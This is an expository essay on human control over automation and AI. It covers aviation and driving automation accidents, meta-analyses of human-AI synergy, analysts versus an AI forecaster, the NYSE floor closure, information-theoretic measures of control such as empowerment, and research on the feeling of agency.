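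Studies of cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver must keep watching the road give a partly different answer. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants in total. Mental workload was about the same as in manual driving, but drivers looked away from the road more, with a standardised difference of 0.51, which is conventionally considered medium. Supervising an automated car may therefore take as much effort as driving one, even though drivers pay less attention to the road, which is the most important part of the task.

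Partial automation increased other activities, such as using a phone, by 0.76 on the same scale in simulators, but by 0.11 on real roads, which was not statistically significant. The simulator figure came from three groups of drivers. Vasta and Biondi found signs that journals had published a biased selection of results on workload and side activities, though not on where drivers looked. In nearly all the studies, researchers told drivers when to use the automation. In the one study where drivers could choose, workload was the same with and without it. None of these results measure crashes, and the review excluded studies that looked only at how drivers took back control, so it supports the claim about attention better than any claim about danger.

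*Past and future human-machine interfaces* argues that excessive long-term automation in aviation and cars causes complacency and a loss of knowledge, and that both industries should reduce it. In aviation, the kind of failure matters as well as the amount of automation.

### Two ways for automation to fail a crew

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet, with the captain on a rest break, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, a loss of lift from the wings. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet. It then stalled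 and fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The probes were blocked for only about a minute, and the aircraft could still fly. But according to the BEA, the co-pilots had not been trained to fly it manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, and the crew never formally identified the stall. This resembles Bainbridge's case, because the machine returned the work without warning, in unusual conditions, to people who had not practised it. It was also an out-of-the-loop problem, because the crew had to work out what was happening while flying.

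The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the captain used a switch on his control column to bring it back up more than twenty times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The autopilot was off, so the pilots were flying by hand in the ordinary sense, but MCAS was carrying out all four stages with no notice to the pilots. It took a reading, interpreted it, chose a response and carried it out.

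Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its final report that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that the flight manuals and training did not cover it, and that its designers had made wrong assumptions about how crews would respond. The pilots would not have learned what was opposing them from more practice at ordinary manual flying. They could stop MCAS by switching off the motor it used, as another crew had done on the same aircraft's previous flight before landing safely. But when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX suffered a similar fault in March 2019, the crew switched off the motor, could not then correct the aircraft's trim by turning a wheel by hand, and apparently turned the motor back on. All 157 people on board died.

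False sensor readings set off both the Air France and the MCAS accidents. The Air France autopilot disconnected when its readings disagreed, while MCAS relied on a single reading and kept acting on it. Making automation slower to disconnect might have helped the Air France crew but would not have helped the 737 MAX crews. An investigator, or a fund manager buying trading software, has to consider both whether people can take over if the automation stops and whether they can stop it if it keeps running.

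### High automation with high control

In 2020 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed treating automation and human control as separate dimensions, so that a design can be high or low on each. He rejects the idea, suggested by the ten-level scale, that a person must lose control as a machine does more. A piano has little automation and gives the player a lot of control. A car's airbag is highly automated and gives its user almost no control, which is reasonable because it has to inflate in a fraction of a second. A digital camera is high on both. It sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer frames the picture, sees a preview, changes the settings if necessary and decides when to shoot.

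Shneiderman's examples show that the combination is possible, though a camera is a convenient case because a photographer who dislikes the result can usually take another picture. His criticism applies more to the single scale than to the four stages, which already allow a machine to carry out every action while a person makes every choice. The second dimension does add a reason to design the means of control deliberately. In a set of slides on automation, NASA recommends transparency, which helps people stay aware of the situation, to reduce the harm when highly automated systems fail. Onnasch's team looked for a benefit from clearer displays and did not find one, but they had too few experiments to rule one out.

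The fund could apply Shneiderman's idea to the trader's execution algorithm. The program would still split the order and send the pieces, but her screen would show each purchase beside the plan, a slider would let her speed up or slow down the buying, and a stop button would cancel any purchases not yet made. She would have more control over the order than she has now, with no less automation. These controls would let her stop an algorithm that kept buying when it should not. They would help less if the algorithm broke down halfway through the morning, because she would have to buy the remaining shares by hand without having practiced that by using the slider.

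## Measuring what person and machine achieve together

A slider and a stop button would give the trader more control over her execution algorithm, but they might not get the fund a better price. For example, she could slow the buying just before the price rises. To find out whether she helps, the fund needs to know how well the algorithm does alone and how well she does without it.

Researchers therefore measure the person alone, the machine alone, and both together on the same task. In an invented example, a hospital gives the same 100 X-rays to a group of doctors, a computer program, and a similar group of doctors who can see the program's answers. On average, the unaided doctors get 70 right, the program gets 80, and the doctors with the program get 76. The doctors get 6 more right with the program than without it, and this kind of improvement is called augmentation. But they get 4 fewer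 right than the program alone, so there is no synergy, which would require person and machine together to do better than either alone.

If a doctor has to read the X-rays anyway, perhaps because the law requires it, the hospital should give her the program. If the hospital cares only about the number of correct answers, it should let the program work alone, because the pair gets four more X-rays wrong in every hundred. Synergy would have made the pair's score a reason to keep the doctor, but without it the hospital needs another reason, such as that the program's 20 mistakes include more missed cancers than the pair's 24.

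### How a person can make a better machine worse

When a person has the last word over a machine's answers, she can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. For every 100 answers:

score together = machine's score + corrections − spoiled answers

In the X-ray example, the doctors must have spoiled four more answers than they corrected. They might have corrected 6 of the program's 20 mistakes and spoiled 10 of its 80 right answers. A doctor who remembers the corrections could believe that her review is needed to make the results more accurate.

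*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which both outcomes occurred. People from the same pool used the same interface to detect fake hotel reviews and to classify pictures of birds, with a program that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together | Against the person | Against the better of the two |
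|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays (invented) | 70 | 80 | 76 | +6 | −4 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Bird pictures | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

In the bird task, people corrected 17 more answers per hundred than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This hypothesis would explain the pattern, but the two tasks also differ in other ways.

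### The average result

In a meta-analysis in Nature Human Behaviour, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. These gave 370 effect sizes, each comparing people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. To put accuracy, speed and quality on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores), with a correction for small samples. If the X-ray scores had a standard deviation of 10, the doctors' gain of 6 would be a g of about 0.6, and the loss of 4 against the program would be about −0.4.

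The real averages were close to this. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over either alone when people were better than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better.

The type of task also mattered. The average was −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the gain for creation was not, since it came from only 34 effect sizes and had a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.48. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation may go better because it mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that a machine can fill in.

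These experiments cover a narrow range of what people do with AI. About 85 per cent of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, and in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average loss therefore applies mostly to people deciding whether to take an AI's advice. The experiments hardly tested divided work, such as a fund where a trader chooses the shares and an algorithm times the orders.

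Most of the AI in that review was older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with a set of almost entirely different studies:

| | Studies to June 2023, mostly older AI | Generative AI, run of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
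| Effect sizes that include the machine alone | 370 | 171 |

The confidence intervals for the two losses overlap, so synergy has not clearly become rarer, but it is still not the norm. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of which presumably tested models that companies have since replaced. In the update, augmentation and synergy were both greater when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This fits the suggestion from 2024, though experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

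The update has 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers comparing people working with AI to people working alone, but fewer than 9 per cent of these include a score for the AI alone. The rest show whether AI improved people's performance, but not whether the AI would have done better without them. A company could truthfully advertise that its program helps customers even if they would get better results by letting it work by itself.

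AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the update. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions on which papers to include, and most disagreements arose because it could not get the full text. It is reassuring that the result is similar to the one people compiled by hand in 2024, but the researchers ask for larger independent checks.

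Another possible weakness is that most experiments give people little chance to learn. Someone who never finds out whether the AI was right cannot learn when to overrule it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 data and found tentative evidence of higher synergy in experiments that told people how their decisions turned out. When the AI explained its answers, average synergy was positive with this feedback and negative without it. Short trials may therefore underestimate what an experienced user can do. They may also overstate the tool's benefits, because they cannot show whether people's unaided skill later declines. Testing for that decline requires taking the tool away.

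### Stock analysts and an AI analyst

Stock analysts study companies and publish forecasts, including a target price, which is what they expect a share to cost in 12 months. Their work suits the three-way comparison because the forecasts are on record and the later price shows how wrong each one was.

In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built an "AI analyst" from several machine-learning models. They gave it company accounts, industry and economic data, and the text of company disclosures up to just before each human forecast, but not the human forecasts. Between 2001 and 2018, the AI's forecasts were closer to the actual price than the human analyst's in 55.9 per cent of cases.

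The researchers then tested how much of this advantage came from analysts' predictable biases. They trained a program to predict each analyst's bias and subtracted it from their forecasts. The corrected forecasts beat the AI in 48.2 per cent of cases, up from 44.2. An even match would be 50 per cent, so the correction closed about 69 per cent of the gap (4.0 of 5.8 percentage points). Most of the AI's lead seems to have come from avoiding these biases, and less from using the information better.

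Human analysts tended to do better on smaller companies whose shares trade less easily, companies whose value lies in intangible assets such as patents, and companies at risk of financial distress. The AI was more likely to do better when there was a lot of public information. This suggests that their strengths were complementary, so the researchers added the analysts' forecasts to the AI's inputs. The combined model beat the AI alone in 55.8 per cent of cases.

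The combined model also made fewer very large errors. Cao and colleagues called an error extreme if it was larger than 90 per cent of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years. The model avoided 76.3 per cent of the analysts' extreme errors and 32.2 per cent of the AI's, and created few of its own. This may matter more to an investor than a slightly better average. These figures come from a draft of January 2022; the version they published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2024 reports the same main pattern. IR Impact's summary, *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), reports that the combined model beat 57.8 per cent of the analysts' forecasts, but it appears to draw on a different draft, so that figure cannot be compared with the others.

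This is synergy in a task where the machine usually did better than the person. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining the two in such tasks led to losses on average. The difference is probably due to how the researchers combined them. In most of the experiments in the 2024 review, a person saw the AI's answer and decided what to do with it. Here, a model trained on past forecasts took the person's answer as an input and could give it more weight for a small company with many patents than for a large one with extensive public accounts. A person judging case by case would find that hard to do consistently.

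So no analyst in the combined forecast had the last word, or even needed to know that the combination existed. The result gives a fund good reason to keep buying analysts' forecasts, but much weaker reason to let an analyst overrule the model. It also shows only how often the combined model won, not by how much, and the data end in 2018. Analysts might have less to add to a newer system that can read more of their softer information.

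Cao and colleagues looked for analysts who used AI themselves. They followed the arrival of "alternative data", such as satellite pictures of shops' car parks, which need machine learning to process. Once such data became available for a company, analysts covering it improved relative to the AI benchmark, mostly those at brokers that had been hiring AI staff. These analysts kept the final say over their forecasts. But the researchers inferred from the timing and the hiring that the analysts were using the data, and brokers that hire AI staff may also be improving in other ways.

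### The closure of the New York trading floor

On 23 March 2020 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) closed its trading floor because of COVID-19, a rare case of a whole market removing people and later bringing them back. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020), about 80 per cent of trading volume was electronic just before the pandemic. On the floor, brokers carried out orders for clients, and designated market makers had a duty to keep trading in their assigned shares fair and orderly. The closure stopped the brokers from trading and ended face-to-face contact, but the market makers carried on remotely.

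The NYSE's own researchers compared the month before the closure with the weeks after it and found that the average spread had widened. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the closure from that of the pandemic, which was upsetting every share market at the time. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in a similar untreated group from the change in the treated group. The comparison group was Nasdaq-listed shares, since Nasdaq has no trading floor.

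Suppose, in invented numbers, that the average spread rose from 10 cents to 16 on NYSE shares and from 10 cents to 14 on similar Nasdaq shares. The pandemic presumably explains the 4-cent rise that both groups share, so the estimated effect of closing the floor is (16 − 10) − (14 − 10), or 2 cents. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the closure, which is a strong assumption for March 2020. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced large emergency measures the day the floor closed, and they may not have affected NYSE and Nasdaq companies equally.

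Brogaard and colleagues found that spreads and pricing errors both rose for NYSE shares relative to the comparison group. A pricing error is the gap between a share's trading price and an estimate of what that price should have been. *Not so fast, robots* (2023), a press release from Roesch's university, the University at Buffalo, reports that pricing errors rose by 2 to 6 per cent. An average error of 1 cent would have become 1.02 to 1.06 cents, which is small for one trade but adds up over several billion shares a day.

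The NYSE reopened its floor in stages, which provides a further check. On 26 May, a reduced number of floor brokers returned while the market makers stayed remote (NYSE, 2020). Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020) reports that some market makers could then return too, but could not accept spoken bids and offers. Brogaard and colleagues used two partial reopenings, apparently these, to investigate why the floor mattered. If market panic had caused the harm, there would be no particular reason to expect it to ease for NYSE shares on the dates when people returned. Because different people returned under different rules each time, the researchers could also compare possible causes. They concluded that meeting in person helps traders pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch adds in the press release that the floor also matters because clients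 can leave a broker some freedom to act on their behalf.

Other evidence from the same closure points the other way. *Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) studied the closing auction, which sets each share's official price at the end of the day. In the minutes before the auction, the exchange publishes running estimates of the price and the number of shares that will trade. While the floor was closed, the volume already matched at 3.55 p.m. rose from 56 to 84 per cent of the final volume, and the published price was closer to the final one. These improvements, measured against Nasdaq, disappeared when the floor reopened.

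Hu and Murphy attribute this to the brokers' privileges. Most traders had to submit their auction orders by 3.50 p.m., but floor brokers could enter or cancel theirs until seconds before 4 p.m., and the published estimates left the brokers' orders out until 3.55. Any study of trading without the brokers is therefore also a study of trading without these privileges. An early draft by Brogaard and colleagues, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found that the closure did the most harm around the opening and closing auctions, almost exactly where Hu and Murphy found an improvement. Both could be right, because Brogaard's team measured the cost and stability of trading, while Hu and Murphy mainly measured how well the published estimates predicted the auction.

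The study compared a market of algorithms and floor traders with one that had lost most of its floor trading, and found that the mixed market worked better on several measures. It did not test the claim in the press release's headline, "Humans are still the best stock traders", and a floor broker might still lose badly to an algorithm in a direct contest.

### A copilot for a brain-computer interface

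A brain-computer interface turns signals from a person's brain into commands for a device, such as a cursor or a robotic arm. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested one that reads signals through electrodes on the scalp. These signals are weak and noisy, so the researchers added AI copilots that estimated what the user was trying to do and helped complete the movement. Three of the four participants had no movement impairment and one was paralysed.

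With a copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times his rate without it. He also used the robotic arm to move blocks to chosen places, which he could not do without the copilot. Few office tools augment their users' abilities this much, although the figure comes from one person in a laboratory.

The missing comparison is hard even to define. A robotic arm with a camera can move blocks without any brain signals. If the score is the number of blocks moved, the arm might do better alone, which would make the participant look like a hindrance. But if the score is the number of times the arm moves the block he wants, the machine alone has to guess, and with eight equally likely targets it would be right one time in eight. On that score, neither can do much alone, but together they do well. The 2024 meta-analysis left out tasks that one partner cannot do alone, so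 we can learn little from its averages about tools like this.

A fund faces the same choice of what to measure. The algorithm can compete with the trader if her task is to buy 200,000 shares cheaply, but if it is to hold the companies that the fund's clients want to own, somebody must first tell the algorithm which companies those are. The copilot also has to predict which block the user wants, and if it predicts wrongly, it may pull the arm towards another. A hit rate does not show how easily he could then pull the arm back, or whether he felt that he was moving it himself.

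### Chess and the shrinking human share

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year he played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and people began to call a player and computer working together a "centaur". In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win an open online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their win to their skill in working with the machines. For some years chess was the standard example of human-machine synergy.

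Cao and colleagues also used it in their 2022 draft to claim that centaurs still had an advantage over machines. They cited a book from 2016 and a magazine article from 2020, and the claim was probably out of date by then. On the Elo scale of chess strength, a player who is *d* points weaker can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the available points. The leading chess programs are now rated roughly 700 points above the best people, so a person can expect fewer than 2 points in 100 games against them. This comparison is rough because people and programs earn their ratings mostly against their own kind, but a player that much weaker will rarely be right to overrule the program. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days for each move, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

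The X-ray example shows how this happens. The doctors corrected 6 of the program's 20 mistakes (30 per cent) and changed 10 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones (12.5 per cent). If the hospital buys a new program that gets 98 of 100 right and the doctors keep the same habits, they correct 0.6 of its 2 mistakes and spoil about 12 of its right answers, so the pair scores about 86. The pair's gain over unaided doctors rises from 6 to 16, but its shortfall against the program alone also grows, from 4 to about 12. A hospital that measured only augmentation would conclude that the partnership had improved, because it would miss the larger shortfall.

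The doctors would probably notice that the new program is usually right and overrule it less. If they stopped overruling it altogether, the pair would score 98. That would be an excellent result for the patients, but the hospital would get the same score if the doctors signed every answer without looking at the X-ray. Similarly, the results of the trader who presses "yes" forty times an hour will exactly match the AI agent's. Compared with what she could achieve alone, they may look like highly successful augmentation.

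## Measuring actual control and the feeling of control

When a trader approves every purchase that an AI agent proposes, the results cannot show whether she controls anything. That depends on what would have happened if she had pressed "no" or had wanted something else. Whether she feels in control is a separate question, since people can feel in control when they aren't, or feel that they lack control when they have it.

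### Having enough responses

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out a minimum condition for control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He called it the law of requisite variety, where variety is the number of different things that can happen or that someone can do. In his simplest example, a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and brightness needs a camera with at least twenty settings to make all the negatives equally sharp and dense.

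Ashby derived the law from a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell holds the outcome. He assumed that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. With nine disturbances and three responses, a person can then reduce the number of outcomes to three at best. She can get the same outcome in three rows by using a different response each time, but in the fourth row she has to repeat a response, which brings a new outcome. In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r*/*c* outcomes. Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction:

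variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

No invention can get around this, because it follows from how a table can be filled in. But the assumption that every disturbance needs a response often fails. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that the environment can absorb some disturbances without any response. A bacterium survives in a complicated environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. The number of buttons on a trader's screen is therefore a poor measure of her control, since two may be enough if most market events do not affect her order.

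Under the law, too little information limits what a person can do, just as too few buttons do. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, and describing what each division does takes a million bits a day. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) His ten signallers can each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter, which gives him 576,000 bits a day, about 6 per cent of the 10 million he needs. He never hears of most of the enemy's moves, so he cannot counter them all, however many orders he can give.

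Ashby also explained how a machine can add to a person's control. If a machine cancels every disturbance perfectly, whoever sets its target always gets the chosen outcome without dealing with the disturbances themselves. An execution algorithm that always finished buying by the trader's deadline, whatever the market did, would give her complete control over the finishing time, but none over anything she could not set, such as which exchange it bought from.

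### Counting control in bits

Computer scientists have quantified the idea of having many effective options. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a general-purpose goal for artificial creatures, which is to seek situations in which they have more influence. They noted that players of the board game Othello do better by keeping more moves available. But counting moves is too crude a measure, because two moves can have the same result and one move can have several possible results.

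They therefore treated the link between a person's actions and what she later perceives as a communication channel, like a telegraph line. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information that her actions can carry into what she perceives:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the action, *S* is what she perceives afterwards, and *I*(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that *S* reveals about *A*. The maximum is over all the ways in which she might choose her actions. If she can reliably bring about any of *N* distinguishable outcomes, empowerment is log₂ *N* bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes. For some invented interfaces, this gives:

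| Interface | Empowerment per use |
|---|---|
| 64 choices, each leading reliably to a different outcome | log₂ 64 = 6 bits |
| A machine chooses among the same 64, and the person can only switch it on or off | At most log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| A two-way control that reverses at random 11 per cent of the time | About 0.5 bits |
| A two-way control that reverses at random half the time | 0 bits |
| A two-way control that always reverses | 1 bit |

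The third row follows from a standard formula. If a two-way control reverses with probability *p*, its capacity is 1 − *h*(*p*), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.11, *h* is 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50. An 11 per cent fault therefore halves the capacity, because the user never knows which of her commands went wrong. A control that always reverses loses no capacity, because she can learn to press the opposite button.

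The machine in the second row may well choose better than she would. The drop from 6 bits to 1 means only that the outcome now depends much less on her, and it applies to a single use. If she can stop the machine at the start of any of the next ten minutes, or let it run, she has 11 possible outcomes, or about 3.5 bits. Comparing two interfaces this way therefore requires using the same period for both.

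Klyubin and colleagues count only the effects that a person can perceive. Being able to make a particular neuron fire adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive any result, even if a neurosurgeon notices the firing. On this definition, a trader whose screen freezes while her orders still go through has no empowerment until she gets some other sign of them. Wiener's patient with ataxia would have little empowerment for the same reason.

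*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the research that followed, explains that empowerment measures how someone could affect the world, whether or not she does. By this measure, a trader who never touches her slider is as empowered as one who adjusts it all day.

### Which outcomes, and for whom

Empowerment does not depend on what a person wants. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) built a small imaginary world to show how badly leaving out a person's wishes can go wrong. A person in this world has one of four goals and gets three steps in which to act, and a robot determines which of her controls work.

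Under one setting, she can flip any one of seven switches at each step, or leave them alone. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits, but none of the switches affects any of her goals. Under the other setting, the switches are disabled, and she can reach any one of her four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all. This gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot designed to maximise her empowerment would choose the first setting because it has more possible histories, even though the switches are useless to her.

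The paper also examines "goal revelation", the amount an observer could learn from the outcome about which goal she was pursuing. This measure takes account of her goals, but it fails if someone swaps the controls. Suppose she has two possible goals, and whichever she pursues, she reaches it 90 per cent of the time and otherwise ends in the same failure. The outcome then reveals 0.9 bits about her goal. If someone swaps the controls so that pursuing either goal brings about the other, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, although she never reaches the goal she is pursuing.

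Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure that starts from success offers any guarantee. They use one that Heitzig had proposed with a co-author named Potham. For each goal *g*, it takes the probability *C*(*g*) that the person would reach the goal if she tried, and combines these probabilities:

power = log₂ [*C*(1)^ζ + *C*(2)^ζ + …]

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so the measure rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, one certain goal and one impossible goal add up to 1, while two goals at even odds add up to 0.5. The useless switches and the swapped controls both get the lowest possible score. The measure still needs a list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue them. The researchers do not claim that it would be safe to build an AI system to maximise it.

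In a simulation of 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations, the same situation scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation 57.8 per cent of the time. Guessing would produce a match about 2 per cent of the time, so the measures are related. But the simulation contained no useless switches or swapped controls, and adding them could have removed the agreement.

A fund could use its records for a simpler check, comparing how often its traders get the result they intended with how often they would get it by chance. If an interface has four equally common results, chance alone would give traders the intended one 25 per cent of the time, so traders who got it 27 per cent of the time would have almost no control over the result. The fund would need to record traders' intentions in advance, because people can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they wanted what they got.

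None of these numbers measures the effect on other people. If a new screen lets the trader cancel a colleague's orders, her empowerment rises because she can bring about more outcomes, but he can no longer rely on his orders going through. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports more generally that interacting with someone whose behaviour one cannot predict accurately lowers one's own empowerment. The trader's empowerment would also fall if she could not predict how an AI agent would carry out her instructions.

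### Four aspects of control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people who write about losing control to AI rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This definition covers more than steering a machine, because it includes choosing one's aims. They give the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so will go hungry even after a great harvest.

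Chin and colleagues think that control needs four things, each of which can fail separately. The trader has to be able to set goals and change them later. She cannot change them if her algorithm accepts no new instructions once it has started. She also needs a working control loop, in which she (or a machine working for her) senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. The loop fails if her figures arrive late, if she cannot decide, or if the stop command takes effect after the order has finished. The third requirement is Ashby's requisite variety, which for Chin and colleagues includes enough speed and reach as well as enough options. Finally, the parts of the system have to pursue compatible goals. A broker's algorithm that chooses exchanges by what they pay the broker could leave her without control even if the other three requirements were met.

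Control has levels, so she might lose control over the timing of each purchase but keep it over which companies the fund owns. It is also relative to a person or group, so the fund might be in control while she is not. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If a faulty program keeps disrupting her orders, she no longer gets what she aims for, but the program has not gained control.

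Their framework also lets people stay in control of what they care about without controlling the AI systems that help them get it. This is reasonable while the systems work, but "reliably" must also include the times when someone needs to correct or stop them.

### Intentional binding

Having control and feeling it often go together. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high. But the feeling also has other sources. *Communication, Machines & Human Augmentics* (Novak, Archer and colleagues, 2016) argues that a device increases someone's agency when it improves her ability to perceive the world, affect it, model it or manage her goals, and that it increases her sense of agency when it allows the actions she intends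 and she can easily tell what state it is in. The paper treats an increase in this feeling as the defining feature of devices that augment people. That seems sensible for a prosthetic arm, because the wearer soon finds out whether she is holding the cup, but a trading program can feel just as smooth while making choices that its user never sees.

People who are asked how much control they feel may give the answer they think the researcher wants, so psychologists have looked for indirect measures. The most popular is intentional binding, the tendency for a deliberate action and its effect to seem closer together in time than they are.

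In 2002 Patrick Haggard and two colleagues asked people to watch a clock with a fast-moving hand and press a key when they felt like it. A tone followed 250 milliseconds later. People then reported where the clock hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. They placed the press about 15 milliseconds later, and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, than when either occurred alone, so the two seemed 61 milliseconds closer together. When the researchers used magnetic stimulation of the brain to make the finger twitch, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart instead.

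Many later experiments ask people to estimate the delay between an action and its effect instead of using the clock. Suppose the delay is always 500 milliseconds. Someone who estimates 400 after steering by hand and 480 after using an autopilot would show 100 milliseconds of binding in the first case and 20 in the second.

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Bruno Berberian and colleagues, 2012) used this approach to study flight automation. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft under autopilot settings that left them different amounts of the work, and estimated the delay between an action and its effect. Binding weakened as automation increased. It was also related to participants' ratings of how much control they had, which suggests that the measure reflected something they could notice. In this experiment, the feeling of control seems to have matched the actual division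 of work fairly well.

Researchers disagree about whether binding requires an intention. The psychologist Marc Buehner argued in 2012 that it comes from causation, after finding it even when a machine caused the effect instead of the participant. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, used virtual reality to let people either cause an event or watch one event cause another, and found binding of similar size in both cases. John Dewey and Günther Knoblich reported in 2014 that people who showed more binding did not tend to rate their own agency higher.

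A defender of the measure can reply that sensing a causal link is part of feeling that one has caused something, and that intention may add to the effect in some settings. But this makes Berberian's result harder to interpret, because an autopilot changes both how directly a pilot's action seems to lead to the outcome and how far the pilot intends that outcome. Either change could have weakened the binding. A fund choosing between two screens might usefully measure binding as well as ask traders how much control they feel, but binding cannot replace that question and does not measure how much control they actually have.

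### What users report about AI

Beacock and colleagues studied daily chatbot users, who described a general sense of being capable. This is broader than the feeling of causing a particular effect, which binding is supposed to detect. The researchers sorted the reported gains into five kinds: completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people, and dealing with institutions. Gains in dealing with institutions were less common, though one parent of an autistic child in Singapore no longer felt out of control after learning what to ask clinicians. Participants generally did not feel more able to influence the labour market, the government or AI itself.

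How much people gained also seemed to depend on their lives away from the chatbot. Those whose lives were unpredictable, because of money troubles or a lack of support from family and friends, tended to describe the largest gains. Some settled and self-confident people described none. A young man in the semiconductor industry, for example, used AI often but said he had felt in charge of his life since childhood. A high rating for feeling of agency may therefore depend as much on the user as on the tool.

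Interviews are good evidence of what people feel and can explain why people keep using a tool that makes mistakes, but they are weaker evidence of the tool's effects. One participant believed that using AI for her e-mails and meetings had earned her more respect and higher pay. She may be right, but she cannot know how her career would have gone without it. The researchers also interviewed 12 participants with a friend or relative present, to catch differences between what people said and what others had observed. A friend can report behavior, such as checking a phone at dinner, but cannot know what someone's salary would have been without AI.

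Sarah Baldeo's 2026 study is much larger, with 1,923 working adults in North America, but it also relies on self-reports. Participants used AI tools on ten simulated work tasks, such as choosing between competing projects or revising a plan when the constraints changed. According to a press release from ID Quotient (2026), the advisory firm Baldeo runs, 58 per cent agreed that "AI did most of the thinking". People who changed, challenged or rejected the AI's suggestions reported more confidence in their own reasoning and a stronger sense of authorship than people who accepted them with little revision.

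According to AfroTech, Baldeo recruited participants through professional networks, online forums, LinkedIn and direct invitations to reach people who already used such tools at work. The 58 per cent is therefore not an estimate for working adults in general. It also does not show who did the thinking, or whether handing it over was a mistake. Steven Shaw, a researcher quoted by Time (2026), distinguishes ordinary offloading, such as letting a device store a route, from "cognitive surrender", in which a person is just following. Someone who agreed with Baldeo's statement could have been doing either.

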